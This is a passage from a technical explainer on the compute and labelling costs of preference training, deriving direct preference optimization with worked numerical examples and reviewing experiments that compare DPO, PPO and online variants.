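The $1.20 is a spot price, for capacity that the cloud provider can take back at short notice. At the book's on-demand prices of $2.50 to $3.50, the same run would cost $20,000 to $28,000. Roitman also gives a cost of about $7,500 if generation and training overlap, although the book's breakdown adds up to $8,200.

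The example covers only the reinforcement-learning stage, so it omits labels, supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training, evaluation, staff and failed runs. The hardware would also have little memory to spare. The half of the GPUs that handle training have 2,560 GB in total, and a policy and critic of 70 billion parameters each would take up 2,240 GB before counting activations.

Costs from actual runs vary widely. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO for *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) cost $702.64 at Amazon's on-demand rate in April 2026, which corresponds to 32 hours on eight A100s. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the cost of reproducing a 32-billion-parameter run at about $10,000. That run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as Roitman's example for a model less than half the size. The dollar figures are similar only because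 the paper assumes $0.50 per GPU-hour, and at $2 the run would cost $40,000.

Published timings usually describe successful runs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports an average run time of 38 hours and 20 minutes on eight H100s for an 8-billion-parameter model, explicitly excluding failed exploratory runs. This comes to 307 GPU-hours, or about $760 at the April 2026 price of $2.49 per GPU-hour given in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

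*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained models to bargain. A single run took up to 192 GPU-hours, while all the fine-tuning took about 3,000, nearly 16 times as much. That total includes several finished models and comparison runs as well as discarded attempts, so only part of the difference is waste.

A method that is fast on a given set of GPUs can still be expensive if it often fails. The single-adapter variant of Hydra-PPO took 23% less time per answer than the two-adapter version, but it was highly unstable, and Santacroce's group needed multiple attempts to find settings that worked. A single full-length failed run would have taken more time than the variant saved.

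## The derivation of direct preference optimization and the costs it removes

Faster or smaller versions of PPO still use reinforcement learning, which requires rollouts, a reward model and often a critic. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs none of these. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the KL-penalized objective that PPO maximizes and shows how to optimize a policy for it directly from comparisons, using a loss much like the one used to train a reward model.

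### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

PPO improves this total step by step. But if the policy could be any probability distribution over answers, there is a formula for the best one. Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ merges the two terms in the brackets:

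$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, scaled up when the reward is high. These scaled values don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

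The table works this out for a prompt with three possible answers and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Scaled value | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The scaled values sum to 2.79, and the best policy scores $\log 2.79 \approx 1.03$ on the objective. Keeping the reference model unchanged would score 0.70. Always giving answer C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39.

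Earlier researchers knew this formula, but it is of little direct use for a language model because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{450}$ different 100-token answers.

### From the reward to a loss

Rafailov's group got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

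In the example, the first term is −1.03 for answer A and 0.97 for answer C. Adding $\log Z$, which is 1.03, to each gives the original rewards of 0 and 2.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. The reward gap between C and A is $0.97 - (-1.03) = 2$, whatever the value of $Z$. The probability that a labeler prefers one answer to another therefore depends only on the two answers' probabilities under the best policy and the reference model.

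The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\phi$, in place of the unknown best policy, and to use the result in the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as the answer's score, which researchers call the implicit reward. Training the policy to predict the labels is thus the same as training a reward model of this form.

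### The loss for one pair

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The following values are made up, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −41 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.5, so the implied probability of the labeler's choice is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 62\%$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. When training began, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

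The next update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A weight scales the update according to how wrong the prediction still is. Here the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, down from 0.5 at the start, and it would be above 0.5 if the implicit rewards were in the wrong order. Rafailov's group found that a simpler loss without this weight could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

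The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the policy's log-probabilities were −45 and −46, the loss would again be 0.47, even though the chosen answer would be 20 times less likely than at the start. Training can therefore make both answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers that nobody compared.

### What leaves the bill

In the cost equation, DPO affects the terms as follows.

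| Term | With DPO |
|---|---|
| Labels, $Np$ | Stays, as does the cost of generating the answers to compare |
| Reward model, $C_{\text{RM}}$ | Disappears |
| Rollouts, $C_{\text{roll}}$ | Disappears |
| Updates, $C_{\text{upd}}$ | Policy updates stay, critic updates disappear, and the reference model adds a little |
| Exploratory runs, $C_{\text{exp}}$ | Stays, but each run is cheaper |
| Staff, $C_{\text{staff}}$ | Stays, with less software to maintain |

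A developer can avoid paying for labels and generation by reusing a public dataset, but the answers in it usually come from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference model, to bring it closer to the model that produced the answers.

DPO still needs some exploratory runs. Rafailov's group reported almost no tuning, using a $\beta$ of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summaries. But in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO extensively on the same kind of summaries and got much better results than earlier studies had.

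The reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. The loss uses only one number from it per answer, and the answers never change, so the developer can compute these numbers once and store them. For 65,000 pairs, they take up about half a megabyte. Even with the reference model loaded, a 7-billion-parameter DPO run needs 126 GB for its models, half the 252 GB that PPO needs.

### Operations per pair

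Suppose each prompt and answer together have $T$ tokens. For a model with $N$ parameters, the policy update ($6N$ operations per token) and the reference model's pass ($2N$) over both answers come to

$$2T \times (6N + 2N) = 16NT$$

For a 7-billion-parameter model and 500 tokens, this is 56 trillion operations, or about half a second on an A100 at a third of its peak speed. Storing the reference model's outputs reduces the total to $12NT$ on later passes through the data.

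Training a reward model of the same size on the same pair also takes $12NT$. A first pass of DPO therefore takes a third more compute than training the reward model alone, but the policy is finished when the pass ends, while RLHF still requires reinforcement learning after the reward model is trained.

The rest of the reduction depends on the number of rollouts. Stiennon's project had 64,832 comparisons and a million rollouts. At PPO's $20N$ operations per token, and with one pass over the comparisons, RLHF would take about $20.8 \times 10^6\,NT$ operations and DPO about $1.0 \times 10^6\,NT$, a factor of 20. The reduction in time should be larger, because DPO skips the slow token-by-token generation. With only 65,000 rollouts, DPO would halve the number of operations.

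### Variants that cut further

SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removes the reference model. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, and it requires the chosen answer to win by a margin $\gamma$. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

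where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Suppose the chosen answer in the example above has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 25. Their averages are −2.00 and −1.64, so SimPO treats the policy as still favoring the rejected answer, although the chosen one has the higher total. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss is 1.89. Averaging keeps an answer from scoring lower just because it has more tokens.

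ORPO also has no reference model. It combines ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a term that raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *ORPO* (2024) counts four forward passes per batch for DPO, two through the policy and two through the reference model, and two for ORPO. The backward passes stay the same, so the operations fall by a quarter, from $16NT$ to $12NT$. DPO with stored reference outputs also needs $12NT$ after its first pass through the data.

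The memory saving is also modest. Roitman estimates that removing the reference model saves 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the policy takes about 1,120 GB, so even the larger saving is 11% of the combined total. Storing the reference model's outputs instead saves the same amount. Roitman also warns that without a reference model the policy can drift or collapse more easily.

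KTO keeps the reference model but changes the labels. Each label rates a single answer as desirable or undesirable, so the developer doesn't need a second answer to the same prompt. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO's loss, which falls when the log-ratio of a desirable answer rises above a baseline or that of an undesirable answer falls below it. Weighting the two kinds of label separately helps when one is much more common.

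Whether this saves money depends on where the ratings come from. Based on the timings from OpenAI's book summaries, reading a passage and judging one summary would take 3.25 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for a pair, so paying people to rate single answers would cut the cost per label by at most a fifth. The larger saving comes from ratings that users of a product leave for free. *KTO* (2024), which introduced the method, found that it performed as well as or better than methods trained on preferences.

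### When the two methods have the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues proved that an implicit reward written as a log-ratio can in principle represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero and $\beta$ is positive.

However, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy only if three further conditions hold. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that Swamy and colleagues consider unreasonable when a dataset mixes labelers who disagree. Both methods must find the true minimum of their losses. The policy must also be able to represent the best distribution, which the derivation assumed by allowing any distribution over answers.

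Swamy's group proved that, without a reference model, two-stage training and direct training give the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy, no matter how few comparisons there are. They proved the same result with a reference model, on the added condition that the network can represent the best policy.

In the group's own experiments with small Pythia models, training on newly generated answers that a reward model had ranked beat ordinary DPO, so at least one of the result's assumptions must fail in practice. Under those assumptions, reinforcement learning would seem pointless, because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling more answers from the policy adds none.

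### Answers that the data does not cover

A fixed dataset constrains the policy only on the answers it contains. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three possible answers, the third of which the reference model never gives. Suppose the first two are equally good and the reference model gives each half the time. A policy that also splits evenly between them has a DPO loss of 0.69. So does a policy that gives each 5% of the time and the third answer 90%, because the first two have become less likely by the same factor.

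RLHF would penalize the change as soon as the policy produced the third answer. If the reference model gave that answer one time in a million, the KL divergence would be about 12, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty would be 1.2 points of reward. PPO applies this penalty to the answers the policy generates, while DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset.

Song's group turned this into bounds on how far each method can fall short of the best policy:

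$$\text{DPO: } O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big) \qquad \text{RLHF: } O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference model, and $C$ is the largest factor by which a policy can make any answer more likely than it is under the reference model. For DPO, $C$ is the maximum over all policies, while for RLHF it is the maximum over only those within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. $C$ is therefore never larger for RLHF than for DPO, and it can be much smaller.

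RLHF's advantage depends on a reward model with bounded scores. If the reward model could give an unseen answer an unlimited score, RLHF would fail in the same way. Developers commonly clip or normalize scores, so the assumption is reasonable. DPO's implicit reward, however, can grow without limit as the probability of an answer under the reference model approaches zero. The two methods therefore choose from different sets of rewards here, which is why Song's result is consistent with the equivalence that Swamy's group proved for any amount of data.

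The third answer may be good. Suppose one answer has only feature 1, another has both features in equal parts, and a third has only feature 2, and the policy adjusts probabilities through these features. Training on a comparison that favors the mixed answer over the first teaches the policy to favor feature 2. If all three answers begin at 33%, training might change them to 9%, 24% and 67%. The mixed answer becomes less likely even though it was preferred, and the third gains the most even though it wasn't in the comparison. This is an improvement if people do prefer feature 2. Song and colleagues consider such extrapolation desirable when the features are informative and dangerous when the answers share no useful structure.

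HyPO adds a KL penalty, measured on newly generated answers, to limit the drift. It requires generating answers during training again, but needs no reward model, critic or extra labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Missing coverage therefore seems to cause real harm, although much less than the theoretical worst case. The proof shows that a very bad policy can satisfy DPO's loss, but not that training would produce one.

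### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

DPO can go wrong even when the data covers every answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes DPO as a projection. DPO picks the reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

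Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely by the same factor. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Because the first is better than the third, DPO raises the number, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$. Gopalan's proof covers large values of $\beta$, where the changes are smaller.

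| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 3 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| After RLHF | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

RLHF does well here because its reward model can score each answer separately, so it learns all three rewards from the same data if there are enough comparisons of each pair. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy that one number allows. More labels in the same proportions would not help DPO, because the example already assumes unlimited data without labeling mistakes.

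A language model has billions of parameters, so its limits are far less severe. But it has vastly more possible answers than parameters, and no one has shown how often this problem occurs in real training.

The advantage can also go the other way. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method performs better when a model is too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect training.

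| What the models can represent | Better method |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the best policy | Equal |
| The true reward only | RLHF, or equal |
| The best policy only | DPO, or equal |
| Neither | Depends on the case |

A developer who uses a small, poor reward model can therefore lose quality that DPO would have kept. The group found the expected pattern when it restricted a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, although it compared RLHF with an online version of DPO in these tests.

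### Rewards that are simpler than policies

Swamy and colleagues offered a different explanation for why reinforcement learning does better in practice. Judging a summary may be simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a reward model could match the true preferences more closely than a policy trained on the same comparisons, even if both networks are the same size. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward.

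To test this, the group used DPO's loss for both methods, so that a difference in results could not come from the optimizer. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. Online training kept its advantage when the group trained all the models on a narrower set of summaries, which counts against the idea that reward models make better use of varied data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, so more generated data does not seem to be the cause either. On held-out comparisons, ordinary reward models also predicted preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did.

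If the explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The group tried summaries of only two words, and the advantage of online training shrank to at most about one percentage point. It also tried rewarding summaries for overlap with a human-written one, which a judge can measure only if it knows that text. Online training then brought no gain, although the policy could still improve, since a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

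These results fit the explanation well, but two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as how much room they leave for improvement. The main experiments used one task, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. Swamy and colleagues say they could not entirely rule out the other causes.

Shi's group gave a mathematical reason why a policy may be harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose each token according to how well the answer is likely to turn out. It must therefore learn about possible continuations as well as people's preferences. The group constructed a task with two-token answers in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the learned reward is of order $(k \log d)/n$ for a suitable reward model and $d/n$ for DPO. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, ignoring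 constants, DPO's error is about 14 times as large.

That advantage requires searching for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical. For a method fast enough to use, the group could guarantee only an error of order $\sqrt{(k \log d)/n}$, which in this example is larger than DPO's. Better evidence comes from the group's experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, in which an ordinary reward model learned preferences from fewer examples than DPO did.

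### What equivalence leaves open

Even if two methods provably have the same optimum, that optimum may be a poor policy. If labelers favor long answers, the policy that minimizes either loss will favor them too. A strong KL penalty can also keep the policy close to a poor reference model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined the effect of the reference model in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026). In the worked pair above, the reference model's log-probability was 4 lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. If the true reward gap is 0.3, people prefer the chosen answer 57% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy reduces the log-probability difference by $0.3/0.1 = 3$, from 4 to 1, so the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while the policy still favors the answer people like less.

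Yang and colleagues concluded that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best policy under RLHF favors the preferred answer in every pair. But their own formula gives the same policy for RLHF in this example, so the example is better evidence of a weakness in the shared objective than of a difference between the methods. A smaller $\beta$ would let either method overcome the reference model's preference, but the policy would drift further from that model. Their alternative, constrained preference optimization, also requires the policy to favor the preferred answer.

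## Experiments comparing direct methods with reinforcement learning

DPO and PPO lead to the same policy only under ideal conditions, so experiments are needed to measure how much quality DPO loses. The first tests, in 2023, favored DPO, but two broader studies in 2024 favored PPO. By 2025, the choice of algorithm seemed to matter less than whether the policy trained on its own recent answers, which is also possible with DPO.

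### The first tests of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task on which they could measure the reward exactly. They trained GPT-2-large, a small early model from OpenAI, to write positive movie reviews, and used a sentiment classifier's scores as the true reward. DPO was the better optimizer on this easy task, earning more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

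For Reddit summaries, DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time, in a sample of 272, with a standard error of about three points. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36%, compared with 26% for PPO.

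The dialogue test had no usable PPO model. Rafailov's group tried a public one, but found no prompt or setting with which it did better than a pretrained model that had not been trained on preference labels. Instead, they sampled 128 answers to each prompt from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO did about as well as this substitute, but nobody knows how close the substitute is to good PPO. The public PPO model had apparently gained nothing from its training, which also suggested that people were running PPO badly.

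### PPO with better tuning

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why PPO did poorly in academic tests even though it had been used to train ChatGPT. They found that three settings made a large difference on APPS, a collection of programming problems. After supervised fine-tuning, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Basic PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

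The same three settings made little difference in dialogue, where they raised PPO's average score on a separate reward model from 0.706 to 0.718. Even without them, PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611, so these settings can't fully explain PPO's earlier failures.

The team also tested iterated DPO. In each round, the policy generates new answers, a reward model (or test cases, for code) labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the labeled answers. The table shows the main results for Llama 2 7B on dialogue and safety and for Code Llama 34B on programming. CodeContests is a harder set of programming problems.

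| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety data, answers rated safe | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

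GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers on 100 prompts and chose PPO's 42 times, DPO's 30 times and neither 28 times. The difference between PPO and DPO could be due to chance. Human raters also preferred PPO, choosing it in 45% of comparisons and DPO in 29%. Their preference for PPO was smaller when it was compared with iterated DPO, 38% to 33%.

On the safety data, DPO needed much more preparation than PPO to approach its safety rate, and it became less helpful in the process. When both methods started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. But that last step lowered the helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86, because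 the model then learned only from comparisons about safety, and refusing is always safe. The PPO model also began to refuse many questions when it was trained on the same reduced data.

The programming results are weaker evidence about preference training because the reward came from running test cases, not from judgments of which program was better. DPO's score of zero on CodeContests looks more like a failed run than a typical result, since Xu and colleagues saw the model write meaningless snippets of code. PPO did not always help. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems after PPO, slightly fewer than the SFT model's 30.0%.

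DPO depends more on its starting model than PPO does. When the team started from a pretrained Code Llama 13B with no fine-tuning on programming solutions, DPO solved 0.24% of APPS problems on average, compared with 12.8% after fine-tuning. PPO solved 13.8% without fine-tuning and 15.1% with it. Raghavendra and colleagues traced DPO's trouble with grade-school mathematics to a similar problem with the starting model. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, and DPO's penalty for drifting from that model made it hard to learn to write out the steps. Some written examples in the right style fixed this and raised performance by 15 to 20%, so DPO still needs such examples, even though it is the cheaper method.

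### What the choice of algorithm is worth

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each part of the pipeline contributed. The experiments started from Tülu 2 13B, an open fine-tuned model, and changed one part at a time. The overall score averages six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table shows the steps that led to the best model.

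| Training | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | Not applicable |
| DPO on the best dataset | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO on the same dataset | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model in place of a 13B one | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with more mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

The choice of data affected performance most. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, so a poor choice of dataset could lower the score far more than a poor choice of algorithm. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated answers separately on several qualities. The larger reward model helped mainly with grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

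The gain of 1.2 points from PPO is also at the high end. On five datasets, PPO's lead over DPO averaged 0.7 points and ranged from 0.1, on Anthropic's human-labeled dialogues, to 1.2. The average difference was statistically significant. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

PPO's average safety gain of 2.3 points over DPO came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena. Volunteers there had apparently often favored toxic answers, and training on their choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, models trained with PPO scored on average 0.2 points lower on safety than those trained with DPO. PPO may have limited the damage from bad labels, but these results give little evidence that it makes models safer when the labels are reasonable.

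Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, Llama 3 8B, and got a similar result. DPO scored 64.1, and PPO with a reward model of the same size scored 64.9.

### Measured training times

The same project recorded how long the methods took. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives times for smaller models trained as baselines for a different method. The quality scores in the table are benchmark averages for Ivison's project and reward-model scores for Rashid's, so they are comparable only within a task.

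| Project and task | Method | Hardware | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison, 13B, UltraFeedback | DPO | TPUv3 pod, size 128 or 256 | 9 hours | 61.0 |
| | Reward model for PPO | TPUv3 pod, size 128 or 256 | About 10 hours | Not applicable |
| | PPO | TPUv3 pod, size 256 | 3 days | 62.2 |
| Rashid, 1B, Reddit summaries | DPO with LoRA | One A40 | 150 minutes | 2.08 |
| | PPO | One A100 | 106 minutes | 2.05 |
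| Rashid, 2.8B, dialogue | DPO with LoRA | One A40 | 152 minutes | 1.73 |
| | PPO | Four A100s | 29 minutes | 1.92 |

Ivison's training times come closest to a comparison on equal hardware. If all three runs used the larger pod (a cluster of Google's AI chips), PPO and its reward model took about nine times as long as DPO. If DPO used the smaller pod, they used up to 18 times as much chip time. DPO went through the preference comparisons three times in its nine hours, while PPO went through the prompts once.

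Rashid's figures seem to show the opposite, with PPO finishing sooner, but the two methods ran on different chips, and an A100 has roughly twice the peak speed of an A40. PPO also generated only 10,000 answers, while DPO went through its full training set. PPO's time probably excludes training the reward model as well. Training an ordinary reward model for another baseline on the summaries took 90 minutes on four A40s, 2.4 times the GPU time of the whole DPO run. The differences in quality are smaller than the standard errors, which come from only 50 to 100 test prompts. DPO's saving can evidently be small when PPO needs few rollouts and a suitable reward model already exists.

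PPO can also run much faster than it did in Ivison's main experiment, where generating answers took more than 95% of the training time. The group tried generating 512 answers at once instead of 64, then updating the policy in the usual smaller steps, so the policy trained on answers from a slightly earlier version of itself.

| PPO setting | Time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 prompts at a time | 60 hours | 61.7 |
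| 512 prompts at a time | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 prompts, two answers each | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 prompts, four answers each | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The fastest version took only a little longer than DPO but scored only 0.1 points higher. Most of PPO's advantage seems to come from the time-consuming step of generating answers with an up-to-date policy. These differences are close to the noise, though. The first row repeats the setup that scored 62.2 in the main comparison, and the two runs differed by half a point.

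### Why fresh answers help

PPO differs from DPO in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the answers. They used the IPO loss, which is related to DPO's and pulls the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target.

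Tang's team borrowed its setup from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a reward model in place of people because measuring over-optimization with human labels would be too expensive. The team used an 11-billion-parameter model to relabel existing comparisons and later to judge the results. It trained the offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online policy, it first trained a second judge, also with 770 million parameters, on the same labels. This smaller judge then labeled new pairs that the policy wrote throughout training. Both methods therefore began with the same information about preferences.

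The online policy reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which should have favored the offline policy.

They then tested several possible explanations for the online policy's advantage. One was that it saw more varied answers, in which case an offline policy trained on the same data should do as well. The team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. It did little better than before, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, so the answers can be somewhat out of date.

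Better answers in the dataset did not close the gap either. An offline policy trained on pairs written by the finished online policy improved only slightly on the SFT model. Similarly, Ivison's group used DPO to train on answers from strong, middling and weak models and got average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. In Tang's experiments, training on answers close to what the starting policy would write helped more, and this resembles the first stage of online training.

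The offline policy picked the preferred answer in the original dataset 60 to 70% of the time, and the online policy did so less than half the time, yet the online policy wrote better answers. A low DPO loss or high accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the finished model. The online policy's advantage also remained with larger policies and with a loss that did not contrast two answers.

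*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compares a wider range of methods and also finds a benefit in sampling from the current policy. It finds a second benefit in a "negative gradient", which lowers the probability of rejected answers instead of only raising that of good ones. Both techniques make the policy concentrate on the best answers instead of spreading its probability over everything in the data. According to Ivison's group, both matter mainly when the best answers are far from what the starting model usually writes. DPO already has the negative gradient, and training it online adds sampling from the current policy.

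### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit. Rafailov's group noticed a slight decline late in one of its 2023 runs and left open whether over-optimization was the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and found over-optimization consistently, for all three methods and at different limits on KL divergence.

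Tang's experiments support the same conclusion. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, in both online and offline training. Offline training used no reward model, but the policy could still fit errors and gaps in its fixed set of comparisons. A developer who uses DPO therefore still needs to evaluate versions of the model from different points in training, which reduces the savings.

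### Online DPO as a middle course

If fresh answers account for much of PPO's advantage, DPO should improve when it trains on them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, and on requests from ChatGPT users, where an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. DPO then trained on pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt.

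The experiments varied how often the copy of the model that wrote the answers received the latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In online DPO, the copy was updated at every step, and in what the team calls semi-online DPO, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The table also includes GRPO, which has no critic. GPT-4o judged the answers for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts.

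| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Not applicable | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
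| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
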